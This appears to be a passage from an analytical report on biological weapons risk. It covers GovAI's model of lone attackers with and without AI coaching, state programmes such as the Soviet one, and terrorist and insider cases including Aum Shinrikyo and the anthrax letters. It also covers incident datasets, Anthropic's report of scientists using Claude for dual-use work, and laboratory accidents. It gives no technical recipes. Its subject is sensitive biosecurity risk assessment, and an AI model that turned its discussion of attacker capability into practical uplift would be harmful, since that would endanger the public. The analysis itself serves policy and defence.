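The chain models described so far leave most of their inputs abstract. GovAI's 2025 report, by Luca Righetti, fills them in for one type of attacker: an individual or group of up to five people, with no direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who makes a virus in order to start an epidemic. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The model multiplies six inputs:

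expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic

"People" means those with enough money to make an attempt. Laboratory success is the share who could make a virus if nobody interfered. Operational success accounts for obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. Intent is the share who would try in a given year. Escalation is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

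GovAI compares the situation without further help from AI to a scenario in which an AI system coaches people in both laboratory work and planning. The scenario assumes that such a system would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, a threshold that trials could test. The inputs that change are these:

| Group | People | Could make a virus, baseline → AI scenario | Would try each year, per million, baseline → AI scenario |
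|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In both columns of GovAI's summary, operational success is about one third or two thirds, depending on the group. Escalation is 20% in both, and the central figure is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

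The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. GovAI puts the cost of the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year.

The likely attacker also changes in the AI scenario. If we multiply the rounded figures in the table and leave out operational success, PhD biologists make up about 53% of the people who would both try and be able to make a virus at baseline. In the AI scenario they make up about 9%, and science and engineering graduates make up about 70%. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts this shift when steps become easier. The biologists become more capable too, but they start from a much higher level and there are far fewer of them.

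Some of the increase in the AI scenario comes from the summary table's assumption that the two less trained groups would try twice as often as at baseline. Keeping their rates at baseline would cut the scenario's total by almost half. The rise in risk would therefore be much smaller if AI made people more capable but did not lead more of them to try.

GovAI rates the evidence for its model's inputs as high for the number of people and the deaths per epidemic, medium for operational success, and low for laboratory success, intent and escalation. It estimated the number of people from counts of American graduates, adjusted for age and wealth and scaled up to the world. For laboratory success, it had to estimate how long attackers would keep trying. It assumed, based on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, that about half give up with each doubling of the time required, so around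 8% would last a year. As a rough check, it looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

Halving the chance of escalation from 20% to 10% would halve both the annual probability and the expected deaths. The 90% interval for the annual probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and from 0.15% to about 13% in the AI scenario. The low end of the AI scenario's interval equals the central estimate at baseline.

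Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. With AI, their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Their starting point was roughly the same as the model's, but they expected AI to add about half as many deaths. This is some evidence that the central figures are not one person's eccentric guesses, but the reviewers were responding to the same analysis, and their agreement can't make up for missing data on intent. In a more severe scenario, where AI also helped people identify dangerous viruses, GovAI's estimate rose to 50,000 deaths a year.

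The central estimates are medians from a simulation, and the range of possible tolls extends much further above them than below. In the AI scenario, the median is 14,000 deaths a year and the range is 1,200 to 305,000. The mean should therefore be well above 14,000, which matters when comparing expected harm.

GovAI chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able actors today, so AI could make the most difference to them. That is a good reason to study them, but it does not make them the most dangerous group. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson, co-author of the 2020 model, have complained that work on AI and biological risk is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". Al Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes them as saying this leaves threats from states and terrorist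 groups "dangerously under-examined".

Failed attempts also cause no harm in GovAI's model. If people who would fail were as likely to try as people who would succeed, the baseline figures would imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, over 99% of which would fail in the laboratory. GovAI does not give this figure, and it seems high compared with the historical record of about one terrorist incident a year, many of them hoaxes. Some failures may go unrecorded, or unskilled people may be less inclined to try than skilled people.

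Assuming the 2.6 is accurate, accidents during failed attempts would cause as many epidemics as successful attacks if about one failure in 1,750 started an epidemic. That rate is harder to reach than it may sound, because roughly three quarters of the attempts would come from the least trained group, which would usually fail by making nothing at all.

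## Case histories of state weapons programmes

The lone attackers in GovAI's model mostly fail in the laboratory. Governments can hire trained scientists and pay them for decades, yet most of their biological weapons programmes also produced little. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries that have had organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century, roughly twice as many as Millett and Snyder-Beattie list. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. Cross and Carus credit only the Soviet Union and the United States with the ability to spread biological agents on a large scale.

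### The Soviet programme

The Soviet programme was by far the largest. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) divides it into two periods. The first relied on pathogens found in nature and began in the late 1920s, after three wars in which disease had caused more Russian casualties than weapons had. The second began in about 1972, the year the treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature, when the leadership turned to genetic engineering in the hope of making pathogens more useful to the military.

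The later programme had five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Cross and Carus put the workforce in the tens of thousands. Some of those people may not have worked on weapons, since some centres gave only part of their effort to the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*. Like most such programmes, it had a secret budget.

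The Congressional Research Service judged the Soviet programme's capabilities to be far beyond those of any other known programme. It stockpiled large quantities of biological agents, including smallpox virus, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Biotechnology and the next pandemic part 1*. But Cross and Carus think the military may never have developed a battlefield doctrine for these weapons, because there is so little evidence of how it planned to use them.

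The Soviet government expanded its programme just as the United States was closing its own, which Zilinskas attributes partly to ambitious scientists. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists who wanted to bring in genetic engineering "play[ed] the military card" to get support for it. Fear also mattered. Soviet officials seem to have increased production of at least one weapon because they wrongly believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same, according to a history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, described in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). It is hard to say which motive mattered more, because the documents from the time are still classified and most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in the civilian part of the programme, who were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions.

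Secrecy kept Western governments from learning the full scale of the programme until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Cross and Carus quote a former head of the US National Intelligence Council as calling this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Funding for the institutes collapsed, leaving thousands of weapons scientists with little or no work. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes continuing concern that others might recruit them. A state programme can therefore add to the danger from other actors even after it closes, because its former scientists have skills that a terrorist group would struggle to develop.

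### The United States, Iraq and South Africa

The American programme ran from 1942 to 1969. President Nixon announced its end on 25 November 1969, and the government destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

Accounts differ on what the US programme achieved. Eukaryote Writes Blog's review of *Barriers to Bioweapons*, by the biosecurity scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, reports that the United States failed to produce a working weapon in 27 years. This is hard to reconcile with Cross and Carus's judgement that the country could disseminate agents on a large scale, or with the existence of stockpiles to destroy. The accounts may differ on what counts as "working", since a weapon can function in a test without being reliable enough for commanders to include it in their plans. The programme's scientists had clearer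 success developing dozens of vaccines, as well as safety equipment that laboratories still use.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie date Iraq's programme to 1974–1990 and South Africa's to 1981–1994. Ouagrham-Gormley counts both among the programmes that spent heavily and achieved little militarily. South Africa's programme had a different purpose from the superpowers' programmes. It used biological agents covertly against guerrilla groups, as Rhodesia had done. Cross and Carus note that most programmes after the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and focused on assassination. Such a programme can achieve its aims while remaining far from able to cause an epidemic.

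Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Iraqi, Rhodesian and South African programmes largely to changes of regime. That does not fit Iraq, whose programme ended before Saddam Hussein lost power in 2003.

### Why large resources produced so little

Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is mostly about management. Making a pathogen into a weapon depends on practical know-how that scientists learn from one another. Secret programmes make this learning difficult because they tend to scatter staff among small, isolated sites, where scientists cannot discuss their work with colleagues in other divisions. Senior officials also have few independent ways to check what junior managers tell them, so those managers can exaggerate results or divert money.

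Authoritarian government makes these problems worse. If a leader demands results and punishes failure, researchers have a reason to invent successes. Their supervisors may lack the knowledge to notice, or may prefer to pass on good news. The leader then gives orders based on false reports, and staff who know better have no safe way to object.

Politics did great damage to the early Soviet programme. Its founder, Yakov Fishman, was purged under Stalin in 1937. The secret police arrested many other microbiologists and put some of them to work as prisoners. The main military institute left the Moscow area in 1937 after an accidental infection, then moved twice more during the war with Germany. Each move probably delayed the work by more than the time spent packing, since small differences in equipment and supplies can make earlier results hard to repeat.

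In February 1938, during the purges, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov declared that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use biological weapons if its enemies did. A foreign analyst who believed him could have greatly overestimated the programme's capabilities.

The American programme operated under less secrecy because developing these weapons was still legal. Its researchers could share knowledge fairly freely at their main site. But about a dozen agencies had some say over responsibilities and funding, and the government reorganised the programme as the country's wars changed. Scientists and soldiers rarely worked together, so good research seldom turned into something the armed forces wanted.

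This explanation has limits, because the later Soviet programme was also secret, divided and authoritarian, yet it became more capable than any other. Bad management seems to have made success slower and more expensive, but a government willing to employ tens of thousands of people for decades could partly make up for it. A small terrorist group could not, because it also has to be secretive and has much less money to waste.

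A weapons programme that fails militarily may still be a serious danger to public health. An army needs a weapon that it can store, deliver and rely on to affect a particular enemy, but a pathogen that meets none of these requirements could still start an epidemic if it escaped.

### Why states have mostly avoided diseases that spread

A contagious disease is a poor weapon for most military purposes. It might spread to the attacker's own troops, allies and civilians, and it could take weeks to have much effect on a battle. If the victim worked out who was responsible, it might retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Cross and Carus believe these fears have long discouraged governments, and that COVID-19 has strengthened the fears by showing how unpredictable a pandemic is.

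Biological weapons are also poor deterrents, because an enemy has to know about a weapon to be deterred by it, and states almost always hide these programmes. Britain, France and the United States gave theirs up and relied on nuclear weapons instead.

There is some dispute about whether states hold back because biological weapons are not very useful or because they are widely considered abhorrent. Cross and Carus give more weight to usefulness, arguing that challenges to the norm against these weapons have grown without any visible increase in the number of programmes. This is only modest evidence, because new programmes would probably be hidden. If states are mainly deterred by how hard the weapons are to control, better biotechnology could weaken their restraint. If the main reason is moral revulsion, the greater danger is that governments will stop condemning violations.

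The Soviet record suggests that even a sensible government might build a contagious weapon. Smallpox killed perhaps 500 million people in the twentieth century, and the Soviet Union stockpiled the virus even though it had nuclear weapons, a large population to protect and a treaty obligation not to. A vaccine existed, which may have made the danger to its own people seem manageable. Fear of an epidemic at home may still have helped to stop Soviet leaders from using the virus. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the Soviet programme also developed agents that were more virulent or harder to treat, but they found no evidence that any state had directly tried to build a weapon that could threaten human existence.

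A weapons programme can have leaks even if the state never uses the weapons, and parts of a government may pursue weapons that its leader has forbidden. Cross and Carus cite research showing that the SS pursued offensive biological weapons against Hitler's explicit orders. In other countries, influential scientists pushed for programmes with only vague ideas about how the military might use them, and the search for a purpose came later. A programme that starts this way could continue after there is any sensible reason for it.

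### How often states have used biological weapons

Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used or may have used biological weapons. Over 85 years, that is about a 20% chance in any year. They lower this to 10% because many of the cases happened during wars between great powers, which are rare.

Even 10% looks rather high given more recent history. In 2025, Cross and Carus knew of no use of biological weapons by anyone since the anthrax letters of 2001. If the annual chance of use by a state were 10%, the probability of 24 years without such use would be 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. But small covert attacks may have gone unnoticed, as Cross and Carus say usually happened when governments used biological agents against internal enemies.

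Japan's attacks in China during the Second World War were the only large-scale use of biological weapons, and their death toll is very uncertain. The worst outbreak in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's records killed an estimated 30,000 people. Eukaryote Writes Blog gives a total of 200,000 to 600,000 deaths, although its author had not studied the case closely. By the 100,000-death standard, a state has caused a catastrophe only if the higher figures are right, and perhaps only if the deaths from several attacks are counted together.

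### Current accusations and replies

In its April 2025 report on arms control compliance, which covers 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive biological weapons programmes and raised less definite concerns about Iran and China. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to file annual declarations about relevant activities, which show what the four governments have been willing to admit.

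| State | US finding | The state's own declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | "Nothing new to declare" about biodefence research |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | One report, in 1990, with nothing to declare |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to develop biological agents for offensive purposes | Two incomplete reports since 2011; previously admitted only "some defensive studies" |
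| China | Military research raises concerns; unclear whether it eliminated its old programme | Reports every year since 1989, none mentioning an offensive programme |

Missing declarations are not strong evidence of guilt. Just over 110 governments filed one in 2024, out of 186 members.

The State Department bases its public accusation against Russia on the Soviet programme, which it believes Russia absorbed instead of dismantling. It points to continuing secrecy and the renovation of a military institute that once worked on biological weapons. The renovation could also serve legitimate defence, and the public report omits any classified evidence that might settle the question. Russian secrecy makes even less sensitive matters difficult for outsiders to check. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) reports that officials gave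 conflicting accounts of an employee's death at a plague research institute in October 2026.

The State Department is concerned that Iran could use legitimate medical and defensive research to produce weapons if its leadership asked for them. The department does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to preserve that option.

Russia has responded to such charges mainly with accusations of its own. In June 2026, its Defence Ministry said that newly declassified US documents supported its claim that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine had done military biological work (Xinhua, *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs*, 2026). A Foreign Ministry official repeated the accusation at the United Nations in October, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*俄外交部：在五角大楼的支持下 在乌克兰本地研发过生物武器组件*, 2026). Neither statement responds to the US finding about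 Russia.

The Russian case relies on American funding for the laboratories and on the dangerous pathogens they studied. Public health laboratories study dangerous pathogens too, so this does not establish a weapons programme. Cross and Carus had described the Russian campaign as disinformation in 2025, before the June release. The State Department itself defines a programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire or keep biological agents for use as weapons. The same standard should apply to American concerns about China and Iran, where the research may also be legitimate and the intention is uncertain. The definition also has a gap, since it would exclude a programme like the SS's, which went ahead without the leader's approval.

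In 2005, the State Department also listed Cuba and Syria as suspects, according to Arms Control Today, but neither appears in the 2025 assessments. The two countries may have stopped their suspected activities, or the department may have changed its view of the evidence.

Some analysts worry more about China than the official finding might suggest. Al Mauroni and Glenn Cross argue that China could quickly turn its civilian biotechnology industry to military use, according to a summary of their article in *Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026). Public sources do not prove that China has an offensive programme. Mauroni and Cross mainly worry that it might use limited or tailored biological effects in a regional crisis. Such use would be serious but quite different from starting a pandemic, and their concern is compatible with Cross's argument elsewhere that a biological arms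 race is unlikely.

### What a few secret programmes can show

Cross and Carus conclude that the number of states suspected of pursuing biological weapons is at an all-time low, but they also say that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect covert programmes, especially small ones. That makes the low number much less reassuring. Allied intelligence erred in both directions in the Second World War, overestimating Germany's programme and largely missing Japan's.

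Among the known cases, the Soviet Union had the most capable programme but is not known to have used it on a large scale, while Japan repeatedly used less advanced weapons. What a government could build is therefore a poor guide to what it would do, particularly if its leaders or its military situation might change.

The absence of a deliberate pandemic is also weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. The dates that Millett and Snyder-Beattie give for eleven countries add up to about 277 years of programme activity. If each programme had a constant annual chance p of deliberately starting a pandemic, the probability of none in that time would be:

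(1 − p)²⁷⁷

This falls to 5% when p is about 1.1%. The record alone therefore cannot rule out a risk of around 1% a year for each active programme, which would be alarmingly high. States' fear of blowback and retaliation is good reason to think the true figure is much lower, but that inference rests on their motives rather than on the count of past years.

Most of those 277 years also belong to programmes that probably had nothing capable of causing a pandemic, so those years are not evidence of restraint. If we count only the second Soviet period, from about 1972 to 1992, the same calculation rules out only annual risks above roughly 14%.

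## Case histories of terrorist groups, insiders and lone attackers

People without government support have rarely tried to use biological agents, and most of those who tried did little harm. Much of what analysts know about these attempts comes from three cases: a cult that poisoned restaurant customers in Oregon, a cult in Japan that wanted to bring down the government, and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

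### The Rajneeshee poisonings

The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru, had built their own town in rural Oregon. They had money, thousands of members and their own medical staff. According to *Going Viral*, an article on bioterrorism after COVID-19, in 1984 they only wanted to stop people voting in a local election. *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks* describes how members spread a food-poisoning bacterium in restaurants and grocery stores. The outbreak made 751 people ill and killed nobody, and the cult did not get the election result it wanted.

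The attackers had enough skill to make people sick for a few days, which was their aim. We can infer little from this about whether they could have caused a deadly epidemic, and there is no sign that they wanted to.

Health officials first blamed the outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned that it was an attack about a year later, after the guru publicly accused members of his own circle. The first official account appeared only in 1997. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) treats the long delay as one sign of how little anyone had studied the subject. Carus also found that nearly all bioterrorists try to keep their attacks secret, often because the plan depends on the outbreak looking natural. Some small attacks may therefore have passed for ordinary food poisoning.

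### Aum Shinrikyo

The leader of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, hoped to start a war between the United States and Japan and to topple the Japanese government, according to *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018). The cult had thousands of followers, including some university-trained scientists, and by most accounts hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried and failed to acquire biological agents, and nobody has shown that this work killed anyone.

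Aum did produce the nerve agent sarin. Members released a hastily made batch on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing a dozen people by Leitenberg's count. An earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto had killed eight. It is hard to see how these attacks could have led to the war the leader imagined.

Lack of money clearly did not hold back the biological work. The cult shared some of the handicaps of secret state programmes, since it worked in hiding for a leader whose followers had strong reasons not to contradict him. But it faced remarkably little outside interference. Carus writes that American intelligence officials completely overlooked the group despite its open hostility to the United States, and Japanese police began large-scale raids only after the Tokyo attack.

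Aum's biological project is the most ambitious one that a non-state group is known to have botched. The organisation was large and tried for years, but its failures caused no known outbreak. This fits the earlier point that most failures release nothing dangerous, although it is only one case.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the illness was limited to people exposed to the spores, but the disruption was much wider. Decontaminating the exposed offices cost more than $23 million, according to *Bioterrorism*, a short official history by the Federal Select Agent Program. Congress also tightened the rules on who may hold dangerous agents.

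The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, finding that he had acted alone. The government relied on a genetic link between the spores and a flask in his care, and on circumstantial evidence about his working hours and behaviour.

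No court tested the case against Ivins. The FBI asked the National Research Council to review the science, and in 2011 the council's committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link to the flask but weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of Ivins's colleagues also doubted that he was responsible. The FBI had earlier spent years pursuing a different scientist, whom the government eventually cleared and compensated.

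The dispute is mainly about which person sent the letters. The bacteria belonged to a strain that laboratories used for research, so an insider of some kind remains the most likely explanation. If the FBI was right, one trained employee with legitimate access achieved what Aum could not with a large organisation and a lot of money. But his intent may have been much more limited than Aum's. *Going Viral* describes at least part of the purpose as spreading fear and disruption.

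### What the datasets count

Lists of biological incidents differ even in their totals. *Bioterrorism*, an analysis of the agents used in terrorist attacks, found 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database. *Going Viral* reports 38 from the same database for the same years, out of more than 200,000 terrorist events of all kinds. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) summarises the broadest recent collection, which comes from START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland.

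| Source | Period | What it counts | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | 1900–2000 | Alleged terrorist cases, including threats | 54, of which 27 substantiated | Not totalled |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 1972–2014 | Bioterrorism incidents, including hoaxes | 42 | 5, all from the 2001 letters |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 1990–2015 | Biological crimes | 24 | 1 |
| *Bioterrorism* | 1970–2019 | Terrorist attacks | 33 | 9 |
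| Binder | 1990–2024 | Mainly ideological attacks and attempts | 28 | Not given separately |

One or two events dominate these totals. *Bioterrorism* counts 806 injuries, and the Rajneeshee outbreak would alone account for 93% of them. The anthrax letters caused most of the deaths. An average calculated from these figures would therefore not resemble any actual attack.

According to the teaching text *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, few terrorists have considered biological agents, fewer have made a serious effort to acquire them, and fewer still have tried to use them. Binder's figures allow a rough estimate of how many stop short of an attack. START lists 593 events involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, about 132 of which included a biological agent. Of those 132, 28 (about one in five) reached an attack or attempted attack, compared with about half of the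 events involving chemical agents.

Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in START's main database has used a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing. Toxins cannot spread from person to person, so these cases provide very little direct evidence about anyone's ability to start an epidemic.

### How much training the attackers had

START also keeps a database of 541 people who used or pursued such weapons, 245 of whom were interested in biological agents. It records the education of only 148. Of these, 105 had at least some university education and 54 had some postgraduate education, most commonly in medical fields.

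The missing 73% could easily change the impression of a highly trained group, because journalists are probably more likely to mention that a suspect has a doctorate than that he left school at 18. Binder judges that these actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skill, and describes sophisticated biological efforts as extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders.

Attackers do not always need training to kill several people. Twelve individuals in the database each carried out plots that killed five or more people, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. These figures cover every type of agent, and most were chemical, so they do not show that an untrained person could start an epidemic.

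Binder found that some of the large casualty counts in criminal cases were unintended and came from the attacker's ignorance of, or indifference to, what the agent would do. START's smaller database of purely criminal events has 71 cases, with at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. These cases are some of the best evidence that an incompetent attacker can hurt more people than intended. But the biological cases among them all involved toxins, so none could have grown into an outbreak.

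None of these databases can be used to compare deliberate attacks with accidents. According to *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* weapons, START's main database includes only events that are intentional, involve violence or the threat of it, and have a perpetrator who operates independently of a state. An accidental laboratory leak would be excluded even if it killed many people.

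### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent prosecutions look much like the older cases. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of preparing the toxin ricin for an attack. In October 2026, a US federal grand jury indicted an Ohio man for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). He had already been convicted of a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge (Salley, 2026, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*). No court has yet tested either accusation, and proof of possession would not show that either man could have carried out a large attack.

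A threat can also cause disruption without any biological agent. In November 2026, US authorities charged an Oklahoma man with mailing public officials hundreds of letters containing white powder. White and Hollingsworth (2026), in *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials*, report that investigators linked more than 700 mailings that autumn to the same sender. The powder the FBI had tested was yeast or flour, but the letters still caused evacuations at election offices in two states. Such hoaxes have long been common in the datasets. Carus confirmed 97 cases in which he could not tell whether the perpetrator was a criminal or a terrorist, and almost all were anthrax hoaxes.

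### Why biological attacks are rare

Most violent groups have little reason to want an epidemic. They usually claim to fight for some population, and a contagious disease might kill their own supporters. *Going Viral* argues that COVID-19 probably made this more obvious and so discouraged more groups than it inspired. One exception was RISE, a Chicago group that in the 1970s wanted to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with people who shared its environmental beliefs. Carus found abundant evidence of other people who wanted mass casualties but lacked the means.

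Other weapons are also easier to use. Biosecurity practitioners interviewed for Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* said that attackers weigh benefits and drawbacks, and that bombs, guns and cyberattacks are cheaper, faster and more predictable. Actual plots support this. START knows of 32 abandoned plots with unconventional weapons, at least 12 of which led to a conventional plot. Aum, too, killed with a chemical weapon after its biological work failed.

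In a study of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, Dass, a researcher in Singapore, attributes their failure to mount large attacks with unconventional weapons mostly to weak technical ability and difficulty getting materials. The number of people who do have the skill is very uncertain. Two experts estimated for Olvera how many people in American universities could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000. Montague, who counted only people with long, unsupervised access to a suitable laboratory, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice unauthorised work.

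Even if Sharkey's higher figure is right, there could be very few attacks. GovAI assumed that 0.3 in every million biology PhDs would try to start an epidemic in a given year. At that rate, 10,000 capable people would make 0.003 attempts a year, or about one every 330 years. The evidence on intent is weak, so the true interval could be much shorter. But on these assumptions, attacks could be rare even if no single barrier is insurmountable, because so few people have both the skill and the wish to attack.

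Police work has probably prevented some attacks. START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, a summary of Binder's 2024 conference talk, gives 308 failed or abandoned plots and 283 attacks across all unconventional weapons. How much credit the police deserve is less clear. Binder said that chance encounters with officers had exposed a high proportion of the plots, while informants and undercover agents had exposed relatively few. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* found that successful interventions often came from surveillance or from searches on reasonable suspicion. Binder suspects that many of those searches followed a tip from secret surveillance. If so, public records overstate the role of chance.

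If lack of skill is the main obstacle to biological attacks, better tools should lead to more of them. If most terrorists prefer bombs, better biological tools may change little, particularly since, as Olvera points out, AI can also help with bombs and cyberattacks. The case histories don't clearly show which explanation is right, because a group with no biologists will find other weapons easier.

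Aum wanted biological weapons, spent money on them and had years without much police attention. That leaves lack of ability, including poor organisation and judgement, as the explanation for its failure. Perhaps lack of interest restrains most groups, and lack of ability has restrained the few that were interested. If so, better technology would make little difference to the typical terrorist but a large difference to a future group that, like Aum, wanted biological weapons.

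### What AI developers have reported

AI companies can see what people ask for before they act, information that court records mostly lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used its AI model, Claude, for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no company had published such evidence before.

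The people in these cases were all working scientists, not novices or terrorists, and several had links to state research programmes. Three cases involved dangerous viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same research could contribute to vaccines, painkillers or other treatments. It is still troubling that one grant application presented the work as civilian although the researchers were to do it at a military institute, and that another scientist told Claude to keep the identity of certain toxins vague in progress reports.

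Some press coverage went further than Anthropic did. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". An Associated Press story carried by the Florida radio station WDBO referred more accurately to research that could have led to such weapons. Anthropic took the cases as evidence of states of concern pursuing research with both peaceful and military uses, and "not of the imminence" of a biological threat that Claude was making worse.

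Claude helped more in some cases than in others. In a project on bird flu, the researcher had access only to weaker models, and Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical. In another, a more capable model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. That saves a trained scientist time, but it doesn't show that the model could give a beginner a virologist's skills. Testing that would take controlled trials.

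Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity connected with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The review covered only such institutions, so it can't show how often lone attackers or terrorist groups ask for help, and the report gives no figure for them. The review also excludes everyone who used another company's model. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and laboratories to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation.

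Intent is especially hard to judge from conversations with an AI model. Anthropic suggests that an openly malicious request often comes from an unsophisticated user, because a capable one would present the work as legitimate. A scientist may also describe his own purpose truthfully without knowing his employer's. Most of the thousands of people who worked for the Soviet programme believed their research was basic or defensive.

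Anthropic warned that the planned bird flu research could produce knowledge useful for a weapon and lead to "costly lab accidents".

### What a small record can bear

No non-state attacker has caused an epidemic on the scale that GovAI modelled, with more than 10,000 deaths. On GovAI's central estimates, the chance of seeing none in the 35 years that START's database covers would be:

At 0.15% a year (baseline): 0.9985³⁵, or about 95%

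At 1.0% a year (AI scenario): 0.99³⁵, or about 70%

Even if the risk had been nearly seven times as high, those 35 years would probably have been just as uneventful. The past also becomes less relevant as technology changes. Anthropic has argued that advances in biotechnology may have lowered material barriers that once happened to protect the public. Olvera is more sceptical about near-term AI but thinks that robotics and automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs. If conditions changed substantially in 2025, only about two years of experience apply to the new conditions, and two quiet years would be likely even if the annual risk were several per cent.

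Smaller events are frequent enough to be more useful. START recorded 28 biological attacks and attempts, an average of 0.8 a year, so a rise to five or ten a year would stand out quickly, even in an incomplete database. From about 2000 to 2024, ideological plots and attacks with unconventional weapons of any kind generally declined, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten.

That decline could reverse without any change in technology. The main surges in attacks came from Aum, al-Qaeda in Iraq and Islamic State, so the number of attacks depends heavily on whether another organisation of that kind appears. START's data collection also ended in June 2024, before the most capable AI models existed. Binder notes that cases often become public long after they happen, so a rise in attempts that began in 2026 might not show up for some time.

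## Accident records from professional and amateur laboratories

Laboratory accidents are far more common than biological attacks, and a scientific mishap may well have started an influenza pandemic in 1977. Nearly all the evidence comes from professional laboratories, where safety officers keep records that outsiders can sometimes obtain. The evidence on amateurs consists of a few surveys and a handful of incidents.

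### The dataset of 71 incidents

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents found in earlier reviews, academic papers, news stories, government reports and documents that campaigners obtained under freedom of information laws. It includes only events involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. This leaves out many common laboratory infections with milder consequences and infections that doctors and nurses catch from patients.

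Six of the 71 entries are deliberate: alleged attacks by the governments of Rhodesia and South Africa, alleged human testing in Iraq and North Korea, Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack and the 2001 anthrax letters. The other 65 are accidents, missing specimens and breaches of safety rules. They include accidents in weapons programmes and research laboratories, and mix-ups in which people handled a dangerous pathogen they believed was harmless.

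The list contains about ten times as many accidents as attacks, but the death tolls are much closer if the 1977 influenza is excluded. On that basis, deliberate events killed at least 87 people, mostly in Rhodesia, where the cause of the outbreak is still in some dispute. Accidents killed roughly 110, nearly all of them in a single release from a Soviet weapons facility. Most of the research accidents infected no more than two people. Manheim and Lewis are moderately confident that research accidents are the most common type of event, but think it much less likely that they are the most worrying.

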